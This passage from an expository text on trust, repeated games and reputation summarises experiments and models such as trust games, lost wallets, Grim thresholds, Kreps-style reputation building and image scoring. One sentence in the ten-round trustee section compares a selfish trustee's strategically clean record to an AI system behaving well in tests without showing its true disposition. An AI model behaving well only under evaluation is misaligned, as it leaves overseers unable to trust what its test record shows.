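But two later experiments with 841 participants found no betrayal aversion. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) made sure that players thought their chances were equally good in a trust game and in a lottery that also paid a second person. Players were more willing to risk their money on the person than on the lottery. The form of the question may partly explain why the findings differ. A trustor who names a minimum percentage doesn't have to turn anybody down, whereas one who keeps his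 money is refusing to trust a particular partner, which may be uncomfortable enough to outweigh his fear of betrayal. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

### Trusting because one ought to

The discomfort of refusing is central to the theory of Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*. In their usual game, a player can keep $5 or hand it to a stranger, in whose hands it becomes $20. The stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. They asked players how likely the stranger was to return the money, and what odds they would need to bet $5 on winning $10 in a lottery:

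| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance players gave the stranger of returning money | 45% | 59% |
| Chance they demanded in a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Players who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Strangers who returned money | 79% | 90% |

In each study, only about 30% of players thought the stranger was at least as good a bet as a lottery they would accept, but about twice as many trusted him. Dunning and colleagues conclude that people trust partly because they feel they should, since keeping the money would suggest that the other person is dishonest and they are reluctant to insult a stranger who has done nothing wrong. A norm that people have internalised needs no enforcement, because they feel uneasy about breaking it even when nobody would know. Players trusted just as often when their decision was completely private.

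Dunning and colleagues found that presenting the same payoffs differently reduced trust. In two further studies, students took the risk 63% and 56% of the time when the partner responded to their choice, but only 31% and 36% of the time when both chose at once, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Other people who read the instructions compared the first version to doing someone a favour and the second to poker or roulette. Expectations about the partner differed a little between the versions, but not enough to explain the gap.

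This theory may be compatible with the finding that generous people send more, though the two seem to conflict. Dunning and colleagues deny that concern for the partner's winnings explains trust, since players were no keener to bet on a coin toss when a win would also benefit someone else. But people may also share money in a dictator game because they think it is proper, and Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that such giving responds to social norms. Such giving could then predict trust because both reflect a person's sense of how to treat strangers.

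Norms seem to influence trustees less reliably. In these experiments, privacy did not reduce trust, but it made trustees less likely to honour that trust. Some trustees apparently return money because someone might notice.

### Lost wallets

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, a 2019 paper by the economists Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd, tested honesty outside the laboratory. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant gave a wallet to an employee at the front desk of a bank, hotel, museum or similar place, said he had found it in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent cases containing business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

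The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner. About 40% did so when the wallet held no money, and 51% when it did. In the United States, Britain and Poland, they also tried wallets with about $94, and the rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Neither members of the public nor professional economists had predicted this. The researchers attribute it to people caring somewhat about the owner and not wanting to think of themselves as thieves, which is harder to avoid if they keep a larger sum.

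Critics objected to using email as the only measure. An employee who keeps a wallet safe until the owner returns is also honest, and customs about contacting strangers differ. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023). They got a similar rate of emails but could recover far more of the wallets, so the original ranking of countries by honesty is unreliable. The effect of adding money is harder to dismiss, because employees in the same country with the same email habits handled wallets with and without money. But the employees were at work and may have worried about their employer, so this is not quite honesty without enforcement. The owner also hadn't chosen to trust them, so the experiment tests whether strangers are trustworthy, not whether anyone trusts them.

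### A guess about people in general

A trustor who knows nothing about a particular trustee can still have an idea of what most people would do in the trustee's position. Statisticians would call this a prior about the population, meaning an estimate made before seeing any evidence about the individual case.

People's guesses about how much strangers will return can be quite accurate. In a study by Kovacs and colleagues, senders expected to get back about 9 units if they sent 5, and recipients said they would return just over 9. In the three countries that Ashraf and colleagues studied, expectations were also close to the average return, except among people who sent everything, who expected about 150 units back and would have received about 100. Other guesses are too pessimistic. One group of players expected 45% of strangers to return money, but 79% did. Such pessimism may last because a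 person who keeps his money never learns what the stranger would have done, whereas a person who trusts too readily soon finds out. When Dunning and colleagues raised players' expectations, the players trusted more and earned more.

People can form these expectations about a stranger because they have much in common with him. They have spent their lives among other people, and they know what it is like to be handed money by a stranger and be free to keep it. If the stranger has similar emotions and grew up with similar rules about sharing and theft, their own reaction is some guide to his. Kovacs and colleagues found a result that fits this idea. People who would return more as trustees also sent more as trustors, with a correlation of .32. But this does not prove that they were judging others by themselves, because generosity could also make people give more in both roles.

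Expectations about how people will behave have to fit the situation. Only 29% of trustees in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's Boston experiment honoured trust, compared with 79% and 90% of Dunning's. The payoffs may account for much of the difference, since a trustee who took the larger sum in the Boston game still left the trustor with $8, while one who kept the $20 in Dunning's left the trustor with nothing. An expectation carried over from one game to the other would have been badly wrong, even though both involve trusting an anonymous stranger with a few dollars.

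How far people can trust strangers also depends on the population. Differences between countries accounted for only 1–2% of the variation in trust across the six wealthy countries that Kovacs and colleagues compared. In Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 29 countries, trustees returned less where income inequality or ethnic diversity was greater. In South Africa, white trustors sent 52% of their money and nonwhite trustors 33%, so even people in the same country may be generalising from different experiences.

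Finally, the average is a good guide only if the stranger is a typical member of the group. Experimenters ensure this by matching players at random. At a railway station, people who approach travellers with a story about a stolen ticket may be much less honest than passengers in general. A traveller can rely more safely on what she knows about people when she chooses the stranger herself, for example by asking a random passenger to watch her suitcase.

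## How does the prospect of future dealings keep a partner honest?

A selfish person has a reason to be honest with someone he expects to deal with again, because if he cheats now he may lose what he would gain from that person later. A babysitter who wants more bookings has this reason, but a passenger watching a stranger's suitcase at a railway station doesn't, so the suitcase's owner has to hope that he is as decent as most people. Game theorists have calculated how much future business it takes to keep a selfish partner honest, and experimenters have tested the calculation on thousands of people.

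### How much future is enough?

Suppose Bill and Rose, who could exchange caps in the prisoner's dilemma, now face the same choice repeatedly. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call Grim, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect in every later round. The payoffs are the same as before, with T = 3 for defecting alone, R = 2 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection.

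If Rose always cooperates, she gets R in every round. Counting the present one, she can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so her expected total is R/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round, because Bill stops cooperating. That comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good for her when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the caps, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. If the chance of another round is three quarters, Rose expects 8 from cooperating and 6 from defecting. If it is one quarter, she expects about 2.7 from cooperating and 3.3 from defecting. By defecting she gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so honesty is worthwhile only if she expects, on average, at least one more round.

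The more a partner can gain by defecting, the more future dealings they must expect in order to stay honest. If Rose could get 10 instead of 3 by defecting, the threshold would rise to 8/9, which means she would have to expect eight more rounds. A sitter who never touches the petty cash because he wants more bookings may still steal a ring that is worth more than all those bookings.

Bill needs to know what Rose stands to gain and lose, how likely they are to meet again, and that each of them will see what the other did. He does not need to know whether she is kind or how she makes decisions. What she wants still matters, since a sitter who doesn't need the money will not worry much about losing bookings. But Bill can often learn that from her circumstances, which is easier than judging her honesty from her face.

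Bill's threat to stop cooperating is believable because, once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best either can do. For the same reason, two players who expect defection from the start will defect, no matter how long they will keep playing. Passing the threshold therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Under a more general result in game theory, the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee on their own.

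### What people do in repeated games

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), the economist Pedro Dal Bó tested the theory on 390 students in Los Angeles. They played prisoner's dilemmas for money through computers, with a new, anonymous partner for each match. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match would continue. Once the students had some experience, they cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters.

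People might cooperate more in longer games for some reason other than the threat of retaliation. To test this, Dal Bó fixed the number of rounds in the remaining sessions at one, two or four, matching the average lengths of the open-ended games. In the first round, 35% of students cooperated when they knew there would be four rounds, compared with 46% when a die roll determined the length. By the fourth round, those rates had fallen to 11% and 35%. Students who knew they were in the last round behaved much like students who played only once.

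Dal Bó also used two slightly different sets of payoffs. The formula gives a threshold of 54% for the first set and 45% for the second, so a 50% chance of continuing is just too low for the first and just high enough for the second. At that chance, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. When there were no future rounds, the students with the second set cooperated less than those with the first, so the difference was not simply due to their being more cooperative people.

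Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Each participant played a series of repeated games with different partners. The table gives the share who cooperated in the opening round of a game:

| | Continuation probability below the threshold | Continuation probability at or above the threshold |
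|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% |

Experience made the threshold matter more, mainly because people learned to defect when cooperation could not last. This helps explain why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found only a weak effect, since their participants played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. From the newer data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game but by 61 points in their fifteenth.

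### Why about half still defect

Even with experience, about half of the players above the threshold opened by defecting. The formula assumes that Rose is sure Bill will cooperate until she defects, but real players are not sure of this. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets the worst payoff, S, which the formula leaves out.

Suppose the chance of another round is three quarters, and Bill thinks Rose either plays Grim or always defects. If she plays Grim, he expects 8 from cooperating and 6 from defecting. If she always defects, he expects 3 from trying to cooperate and 4 from defecting at once. So he stands to gain 2 or lose 1, and should cooperate if he thinks the chance that she plays Grim is at least one third. In general, the confidence he needs in this game is (1 − δ)/δ:

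| Chance of another round | Confidence Bill needs that Rose will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 3/4 | 33% |
| 9/10 | 11% |

Exactly at the threshold, then, Bill would have to be certain of Rose. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the confidence a player needs predicts cooperation better than the threshold does. When cooperating was not the better choice against a partner with an even chance of playing Grim, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games, even if the future was long enough to sustain cooperation in theory. When it was the better choice, 63% cooperated by the fifteenth game. Cooperation rates were high only in games where a player needed very little confidence in his partner.

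Players get this confidence partly from experience. Someone whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually a different person. Two groups with the same payoffs and the same chance of continuing could therefore behave very differently because of whom people happened to meet early on. But uncertainty about the partner cannot fully explain players' choices. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against a computer program they knew would follow Grim, and they still cooperated too little when the future was long and too much when it was short.

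Generosity matters much less between partners who expect to meet again than it did among strangers who met once. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which people who gave more in a dictator game also cooperated more in repeated games, but only when the future was too short to sustain cooperation. When it was long enough, generous and ungenerous people cooperated equally often, and most said they were trying to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

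Most players also respond to defection, as the theory requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute most of the behaviour to three simple strategies: always defecting, Grim, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Breitmoser (2018) reanalysed 145,000 decisions and concluded instead that people randomise and don't follow fixed strategies of this kind. Dal Bó and Fréchette had disputed an earlier version of this argument, saying that a handful of fixed strategies fit every choice in most of the games. In either case, players' cooperation depends on what has happened so far.

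### When everyone knows the last round

In theory, a known ending undermines cooperation long before the end arrives. Suppose Bill and Rose are both selfish and know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in the tenth can affect a later round, so both will defect. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

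People seldom behave this way. They usually cooperate for a while and stop near the end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that even selfish and perfectly logical players can cooperate like this if they are slightly unsure of each other. In their model, Rose thinks there is a small chance that Bill plays tit-for-tat without calculating. A selfish Bill can then gain by pretending to be that kind of player. Once he defects while Rose is still cooperating, she knows he is selfish, and neither will cooperate again.

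With many rounds left, that loss outweighs anything he could gain from one defection. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of Rose's doubt, but not on the length of the game. In the caps example, if Rose puts the chance of tit-for-tat at one in ten, their formula guarantees that Bill will play tit-for-tat whenever more than 82 rounds remain. The true threshold is probably much lower.

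Cooperation can last even when Rose knows that Bill is selfish. In a case that Kreps and colleagues describe, Bill isn't sure that she knows, so he keeps cooperating in the hope of fooling her. She acts as if he has fooled her, because she benefits from his cooperation too.

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) uses a similar idea to explain a reputation for aggression. A chain store faces a series of possible competitors, and fighting any one of them costs more than sharing the market. But if competitors suspect that the store might enjoy a fight, it can profit by fighting the early ones so that later ones stay away. The store meets a new opponent each time, and its reputation works because each newcomer knows what happened to the earlier ones.

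### Ten rounds with one trustee

The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose a trustee meets ten trustors in turn, and each trustor sees everything the trustee has done so far. A trustor gets 0 for not trusting, gains 1 if the trustee honours the trust and loses 1 if the trustee betrays it. The trustee gets 0 if not trusted, 1 for honouring trust and 2 for betraying it. One trustee in ten always honours trust. The rest are selfish, and nobody can tell the two types apart by looking.

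A trustor should trust if the chance of honest treatment is at least 50%. Every selfish trustee will betray in the tenth and last round, so the trustor in that round should trust only if they believe the trustee is at least 50% likely to be the honest type.

With two rounds left, a one-quarter chance that the trustee is honest is enough for trust. If 25 of 100 trustees are honest and 25 of the 75 selfish ones honour trust in the ninth round, 50 will reach the tenth with a clean record. Half of those will be honest, which is just enough for the last trustor. The ninth trustor also has an even chance of having his trust honoured, which is just enough for him. If fewer than 25 were honest, fewer selfish trustees could copy them without making a clean record too weak to earn trust in the tenth round, and the ninth trustor's chance would fall below one half. By the same argument, the requirement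 halves with each extra round, so with *k* rounds left, a trustor must believe there is at least a (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup> chance that the trustee is honest.

If a trustee has a one in ten chance of being honest, the first trustor will trust him, since trust in that round requires a belief of only 1/1,024. A selfish trustee who betrays that trust gets 2 and then nothing, because everyone now knows he is selfish. If he honours it, he gets 1 and the next trustor trusts him too. This remains true up to the sixth round. The seventh trustor, with four rounds left, needs a belief of only 1/16, or 6.25%, so a selfish trustee can honour trust in round six for 1, then betray in round seven for 2 more. That total of 3 is more than the 2 he would get by betraying in round six, so he honours trust for certain in each of the first six rounds.

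The seventh round is different because the eighth trustor will need a belief of at least 1/8, or 12.5%, that the trustee is honest. If every selfish trustee honoured trust in round seven, the belief would stay at 10%, the eighth trustor would refuse, and the selfish trustees would have gained nothing by holding back. If they all betrayed, a clean record would prove that its owner was honest, and any one of them would have done better to keep his record clean. So only some of them betray. Of 100 trustees, 10 are honest and 90 are selfish, and 20 of the selfish ones betray. That leaves 80 with clean records, and the 10 honest trustees make up 12.5% of them.

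| Round | Chance that a trustee with a clean record is honest | Chance that the trustor trusts him | Chance that a selfish trustee betrays, if trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 57% |
| 9 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

From the eighth round on, trustors trust half the time, so a selfish trustee expects to gain as much from honouring trust (1 now and an even chance of 2 next time) as from betraying it (2 now). The last three rows assume that every earlier trustor trusted him. If one refuses, the trustee gets no chance to improve his record, and later trustors, who need stronger evidence, also refuse.

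After six rounds of perfect conduct, the chance that the trustee is honest is still exactly 10%, because honest and selfish trustees have behaved identically. As Kreps and colleagues put it, the other player "infers nothing from the observed behavior" until the end is near. Someone who wrongly assumed that selfish trustees betray half the time would be about 88% sure after those six rounds that this one was honest. Concern for reputation can therefore make a trustee behave well without showing whether they are honest. The same difficulty arises in judging an AI system by its behaviour in tests.

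The first six trustors are still right to trust, because they can predict what the trustee will do without knowing why he does it. The risk is in assuming that he will behave the same way when his circumstances change. A clean record is better evidence of his character if it includes occasions when a selfish person would have cheated. In this game, honouring trust in the ninth round raises the probability that the trustee is honest from 25% to 50%, while honouring it in the first six rounds does not change that probability.

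People learn from how a partner behaves. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, which pooled 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that how often the partner reciprocated was by far the strongest influence on how trust developed. In experiments where the partner came from either the participant's own group or another one, people learned from his behaviour in both cases. Past behaviour is a good guide to the next round as long as the partner's incentives stay the same.

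### When do people betray in the laboratory?

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) turned this kind of game into an experiment about loans. A borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see whether the borrower had repaid earlier loans. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting on a loan than by repaying it, but the experimenters paid a few borrowers more for repaying. Lenders knew how common these reliable borrowers were, but not whether they were facing one.

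The economist David Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the version in which one borrower in three was reliable. A lender got 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted and got 10 for not lending, so lending made sense only if the lender was at least 11/14, or about 79%, sure of repayment. Each extra round therefore multiplies the required probability that the borrower is reliable by 11/14, instead of halving it. With that probability starting at one in three, an ordinary borrower should repay for certain in the first three rounds, and defaults should begin in the fourth.

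Defaults roughly followed this pattern, becoming more frequent as the end approached, but they began later and were fewer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders already believed, when they arrived, that about 17% of the ordinary borrowers would repay as if they were reliable. Adding this "homemade" belief to the calculation moves the first predicted defaults from the fourth round to the fifth. The same 17% also fitted sessions with fewer reliable borrowers, and even those with none.

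That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Camerer and Weigelt estimated the 17% from only a small part of their data, the round in which defaults first became common. When Schmidt fitted several models to all of the data, he found that the size of the adjustment varied between versions of the experiment. Some lenders also lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which should never happen under the theory.

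Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, found a more serious problem. They got similar results with the same payoffs, but then they reduced what borrowers gained by defaulting. In the ten-round trust game, the theory oddly predicts that if betrayal paid 1.5 instead of 2, selfish trustees would betray exactly as often as before, but trustors in the last three rounds would trust a third of the time instead of half. They would trust less even though there was less to gain by betraying them, because less trust would be enough to make honouring it worthwhile. The borrowers and lenders did not behave this way, and no homemade belief could explain what they did instead.

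Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma also give the theory mixed support. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people cooperated more in ten-round games than in single ones, and more in early rounds than in late ones, as the theory predicts. But in a similar experiment, only a quarter of the players behaved consistently with the theory.

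Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tried to remove the uncertainty on which the theory depends. Their participants played five ten-round games in which one player moved first and the other responded. They then played five more against new partners, and the first movers could now see how the responders had behaved in the earlier games, when the responders did not know their behavior would be revealed. Cooperation rose slightly, although under the theory it should have fallen, because a selfish responder whose record gave him away could no longer pass as a tit-for-tat player. First movers trusted responders with good records more, but they did not trust those with bad records any less.

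Cox and colleagues propose a simpler explanation. Each player guesses when the other will start defecting and plans to stop cooperating shortly before that, without considering that the other is making the same calculation. Their paper cites an experiment in which people played in teams of two and discussed their moves in a private chat. The teams talked about defecting one round before their opponents, but the experimenters found no sign that the teams were trying to pass as a different type of player.

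The formal theory therefore describes many people's thinking poorly, though some do seem to be building a reputation. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, players could make one choice for if the current round was the last and another for if it wasn't. Between a third and two thirds of the cooperating responders cooperated only if the game would continue. For someone judging a partner's record, it makes little difference whether the partner was imitating an honest person or just waiting for the right moment to defect, because he would have behaved well early on in either case.

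Dal Bó and Fréchette also cite a pooled analysis of games with a fixed number of rounds, in which cooperation always dropped close to zero in the last round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that how much people cooperate at the beginning depends strongly on the payoffs, although in theory they should defect from the start whatever the payoffs are. With experience, players learn to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, and that round moves earlier only very slowly.

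### Uncertain endings

Most relationships have no announced last round, which helps keep people honest. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. (Common knowledge means both players know the number, both know that they both know it, and so on.) In an experiment that Cox and colleagues describe, uncertainty about the number of rounds kept cooperation going until closer to the end. Many players kept cooperating even after the experimenters privately told them how many rounds were left.

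Another experiment compared known, random and unclear endings and found no significant difference in cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider the experiment uninformative because each person played only one repeated game and had no chance to learn. They also report that, after a lot of experience with repeated trust games, people were more trusting and trustworthy when the ending was random than when it was fixed.

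An uncertain ending protects the trustor only if the trustee is uncertain too. A babysitter stays honest because of his own estimate of the chance of another booking. If he has decided to move away and hasn't told the parents, they will still expect many more evenings because of his long record. He knows that this evening is the last, so he no longer has that reason to behave well, and the parents have no new evidence to warn them.

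### Mistakes

Grim works badly if people make mistakes. Suppose Bill and Rose both mean to cooperate, but each accidentally defects 5% of the time. At least one of them makes a mistake in about 10% of rounds, so the first mistake comes, on average, around the tenth round, and then neither ever cooperates again. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If Bill defects once by accident, Rose defects in the next round while Bill goes back to cooperating. Bill then copies her defection, and they take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

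Schmidt gives the example of a creditor who has not received a payment. The debtor may have forgotten to send it, the cheque may have got lost in the post, or she may never have intended to pay. In his version of the lending game, everyone knows that actions sometimes go wrong by accident, so a single default no longer proves that a borrower is unreliable. How much it matters depends on what lenders believed before. If honest borrowers miss 5% of payments and dishonest ones miss half, one missed payment might lower lenders' confidence that a borrower is honest from 99% to about 91%, but for another borrower it might fall from 50% to about 9%. It makes sense to send the first a reminder and to stop lending to the second.

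But dishonest people can exploit this leniency. In Schmidt's model, a borrower with a good enough reputation can default on purpose and still expect another loan, because lenders will probably attribute the default to bad luck. Frequent accidents also weaken the incentive to be honest. With the payoffs from the one-in-three experiment, a selfish borrower in the seventh round never wants to repay if chance decides more than about 29% of actions, because the last lender is too likely to refuse him by accident.

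### Actions that nobody sees

People cannot respond to a betrayal they do not notice. Suppose Bill and Rose exchange their caps through a careless courier, and Bill discovers a defection only with probability *q*, though he never accuses Rose falsely. Defecting still gains her 1, but she loses his future cooperation only if he finds out, so the threshold for the chance of another exchange rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + *q*). That chance has to be at least two thirds if Bill notices half of her defections, and at least 91% if he notices one in ten.

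In practice Bill would probably make false accusations too, because he couldn't tell a lost cap from one that Rose had kept. He would have to choose between punishing her when she had done nothing wrong and letting some real defections pass. Dal Bó mentions an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette in which players received only a noisy signal of what had happened. As the theory predicts, they cooperated less when the signal was noisier.

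As *q* approaches zero, the threshold approaches one, and at zero no amount of future business can keep a partner honest. If a driver can never find out whether her car needed the repairs she paid for, the prospect of her repeat business gives the mechanic no reason to be honest.

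## How does reputation work among people who have never met?

Someone who will never deal with you again can still have a reason to treat you honestly if other people will hear what he did. A babysitter who is moving to another town expects no more bookings from the parents he works for now, but he may want a reference from them to find work in the new town. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity because the people who reward or penalise him are not the ones he helped or harmed.

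### Keeping score

The best-known model of indirect reciprocity comes from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each meeting pairs a donor with a recipient at random, and the same two people almost never meet twice. The donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or do nothing. Everyone starts with an image score of zero. Helping adds one point to the donor's score and refusing subtracts one. Each player helps anyone whose score reaches that player's threshold, so a player with a very low threshold helps everybody and one with a very high threshold helps nobody.

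Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 of these players, who each had an average of 2.5 meetings per generation. Each act of help gave the recipient 1 point and took 0.1 from the helper. Players who did well left more offspring, who inherited their threshold. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero, which meant helping anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. When a few offspring had random thresholds instead, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Players who helped everybody did as well as the more selective ones while there was nobody to refuse, so they sometimes became common by chance. Defectors could then exploit them.

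A simpler version of the model shows when helping pays. A person's reputation is now just good or bad, depending on what he did the last time he was a donor. Other people refuse to help him only if they know that his reputation is bad, and each of them knows it with probability *q*. If he refuses to help someone, he saves *c*, but his reputation is bad until he is next a donor. He is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in each round, so in a long game he will need help once, on average, before then. With probability *q* he will not get it. Refusing therefore costs him *qb* on average, and helping is worthwhile when *qb* > *c*, or

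*q* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose helping costs 2 francs and is worth 4 to the recipient, so *c*/*b* is one half. If donors know 75% of reputations, refusing saves 2 francs but loses 3 on average, so even a selfish person should help. If they know only 40%, refusing loses 1.60 francs on average, so a selfish person should refuse. The game must also last long enough for a bad reputation to matter. Nowak and Sigmund's formula for the average number of rounds needed is (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), where *q* is the share of reputations donors know. It gives five rounds when donors know 75% of reputations and three when they know all of them.

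In a large group, someone deciding whether to help a stranger is less likely to know that stranger's reputation. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each meeting, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Why refusing a cheat is a problem

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help loses a point, whether he turns away a known cheat or an honest person. If *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, he loses more from the lower score than he saves by refusing, so a selfish donor should help the cheat as well. But if everybody does that, cheats get as much help as anyone else and nobody has a reason to be honest. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) describes a similar result by Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein, who found that players who care only about keeping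 their own score high can invade a population of image scorers.

The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule, called standing, that avoids this problem. A person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing his own good name. A stricter rule, called judging, also condemns anyone who helps a person in bad standing. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, compare the rules, which give these verdicts on a donor who was in good standing:

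| What the donor does | Scoring | Standing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

To find rules that work, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa combined 16 ways of deciding whom to help with 256 ways of judging donors, and examined all 4,096 pairs. Only eight pairs, now called the "leading eight", produced high levels of cooperation and could resist every other way of behaving. Under all eight, people earn a good reputation by helping someone good and a bad one by refusing to, but a good person can refuse to help a bad one and stay in good standing. The eight include standing and judging, but not scoring. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) adds that simulated agents who begin by always defecting can learn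 any of the eight. In a limiting case of that model, they keep cooperating if the weight they give to future payoffs is greater than *c*/*b*.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 pairs by letting observers also consider what the other player did. They tested the pairs in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and found 1,024 that were highly cooperative and highly stable. In all 1,024, people in good standing cooperate with the good and defect against the bad, and the community approves of exactly those who follow its own rule. Only two of the leading eight fit this description.

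Only one of the eight rules was stable in every game that Peña and colleagues considered. Under that rule, people who lose their good reputation cooperate with everyone, including others in bad standing, until they regain it. The proof assumes that people always act as they intend and that observers rarely make mistakes.

### When observers disagree

These results also assume that everyone has the same opinion of each person. In the model by Peña and colleagues, one observer judges each meeting and the whole community accepts that judgment. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) makes the same assumption, but acknowledges that in many real situations people form their own views and may disagree.

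Suppose Ann has seen Carl cheat and Ben has not. Ann refuses to help Carl, which is right under the standing rule. But Ben thinks Carl is honest, so he thinks badly of Ann and refuses to help her. Dana, who respects Ann, then thinks badly of Ben. Ann and Ben have both followed the rule, yet each now has a bad reputation with someone. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* warns that disagreements like this can set off a cascade of bad reputations that ends in defection.

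Simple scoring does not spread disagreement in this way, because everyone who sees Ann refuse takes a point off her score, whatever they think of Carl. Finer scores can also help people who use the more sophisticated rules. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces "good" and "bad" with a range of scores and has people cooperate with anyone above a threshold. One mistaken observation then usually changes a person's score without changing how others treat him. With these scores, four of the leading eight rules can sustain cooperation even when information is private and unreliable.

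Gossip can help people reach the same opinion, but it can also spread false rumours. Under the standing rule, a stingy donor has a reason to lie, because he can excuse a refusal by claiming that the recipient was a cheat. Nowak and Sigmund call scoring "fool-proof" in this respect, because a person's score depends only on what he did, not on the stories.

Hearing from several people helps if they know about different events or saw the same one for themselves. If each of three such sources is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right roughly 90% of the time. If all three heard the story from the same person, asking the second and third adds nothing.

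### How people judge one another in experiments

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested image scoring on 79 Swiss students in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000). *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. The students played in eight groups under pseudonyms, and in each of six rounds every student was a donor once and a recipient once. After seeing all of the recipient's earlier decisions, a donor could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. The experimenters told students that the recipient could never repay them. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher average image scores than those who did not.

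*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 people in London. Recipients who got money had scores that were on average 0.92 points above the group's average for that round, while those who were refused were on average 0.46 points below it. Eight players gave every time they could and three never gave, so the effect was not universal.

These results fit standing as well as image scoring, so Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment to tell them apart. They secretly instructed one player in each of 23 groups never to give. The other players soon had good reason to refuse him in return, which should not have harmed their reputations under the standing rule. But their groups penalised players who refused him almost as often as image scorers would have. Players seemed to expect this, because they gave more often to other people after refusing him.

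Milinski suggests that people keep to simple scoring because they seldom have the information that standing requires. To know whether Ann was right to refuse Carl, you need to know whether Carl was right to refuse the person before him, and so on. If you don't know about one of these refusals, you may not be able to judge Ann at all, whereas a total of +15 is still positive if you missed a few of her decisions.

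Not all the evidence supports Milinski. He says that another experiment, by Gary Bolton and colleagues, had similar results, but Charness and colleagues read it as supporting standing. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, volunteers in Japan read about donors who helped or refused people with good or bad reputations. The volunteers did not clearly approve or disapprove of refusing someone with a bad reputation.

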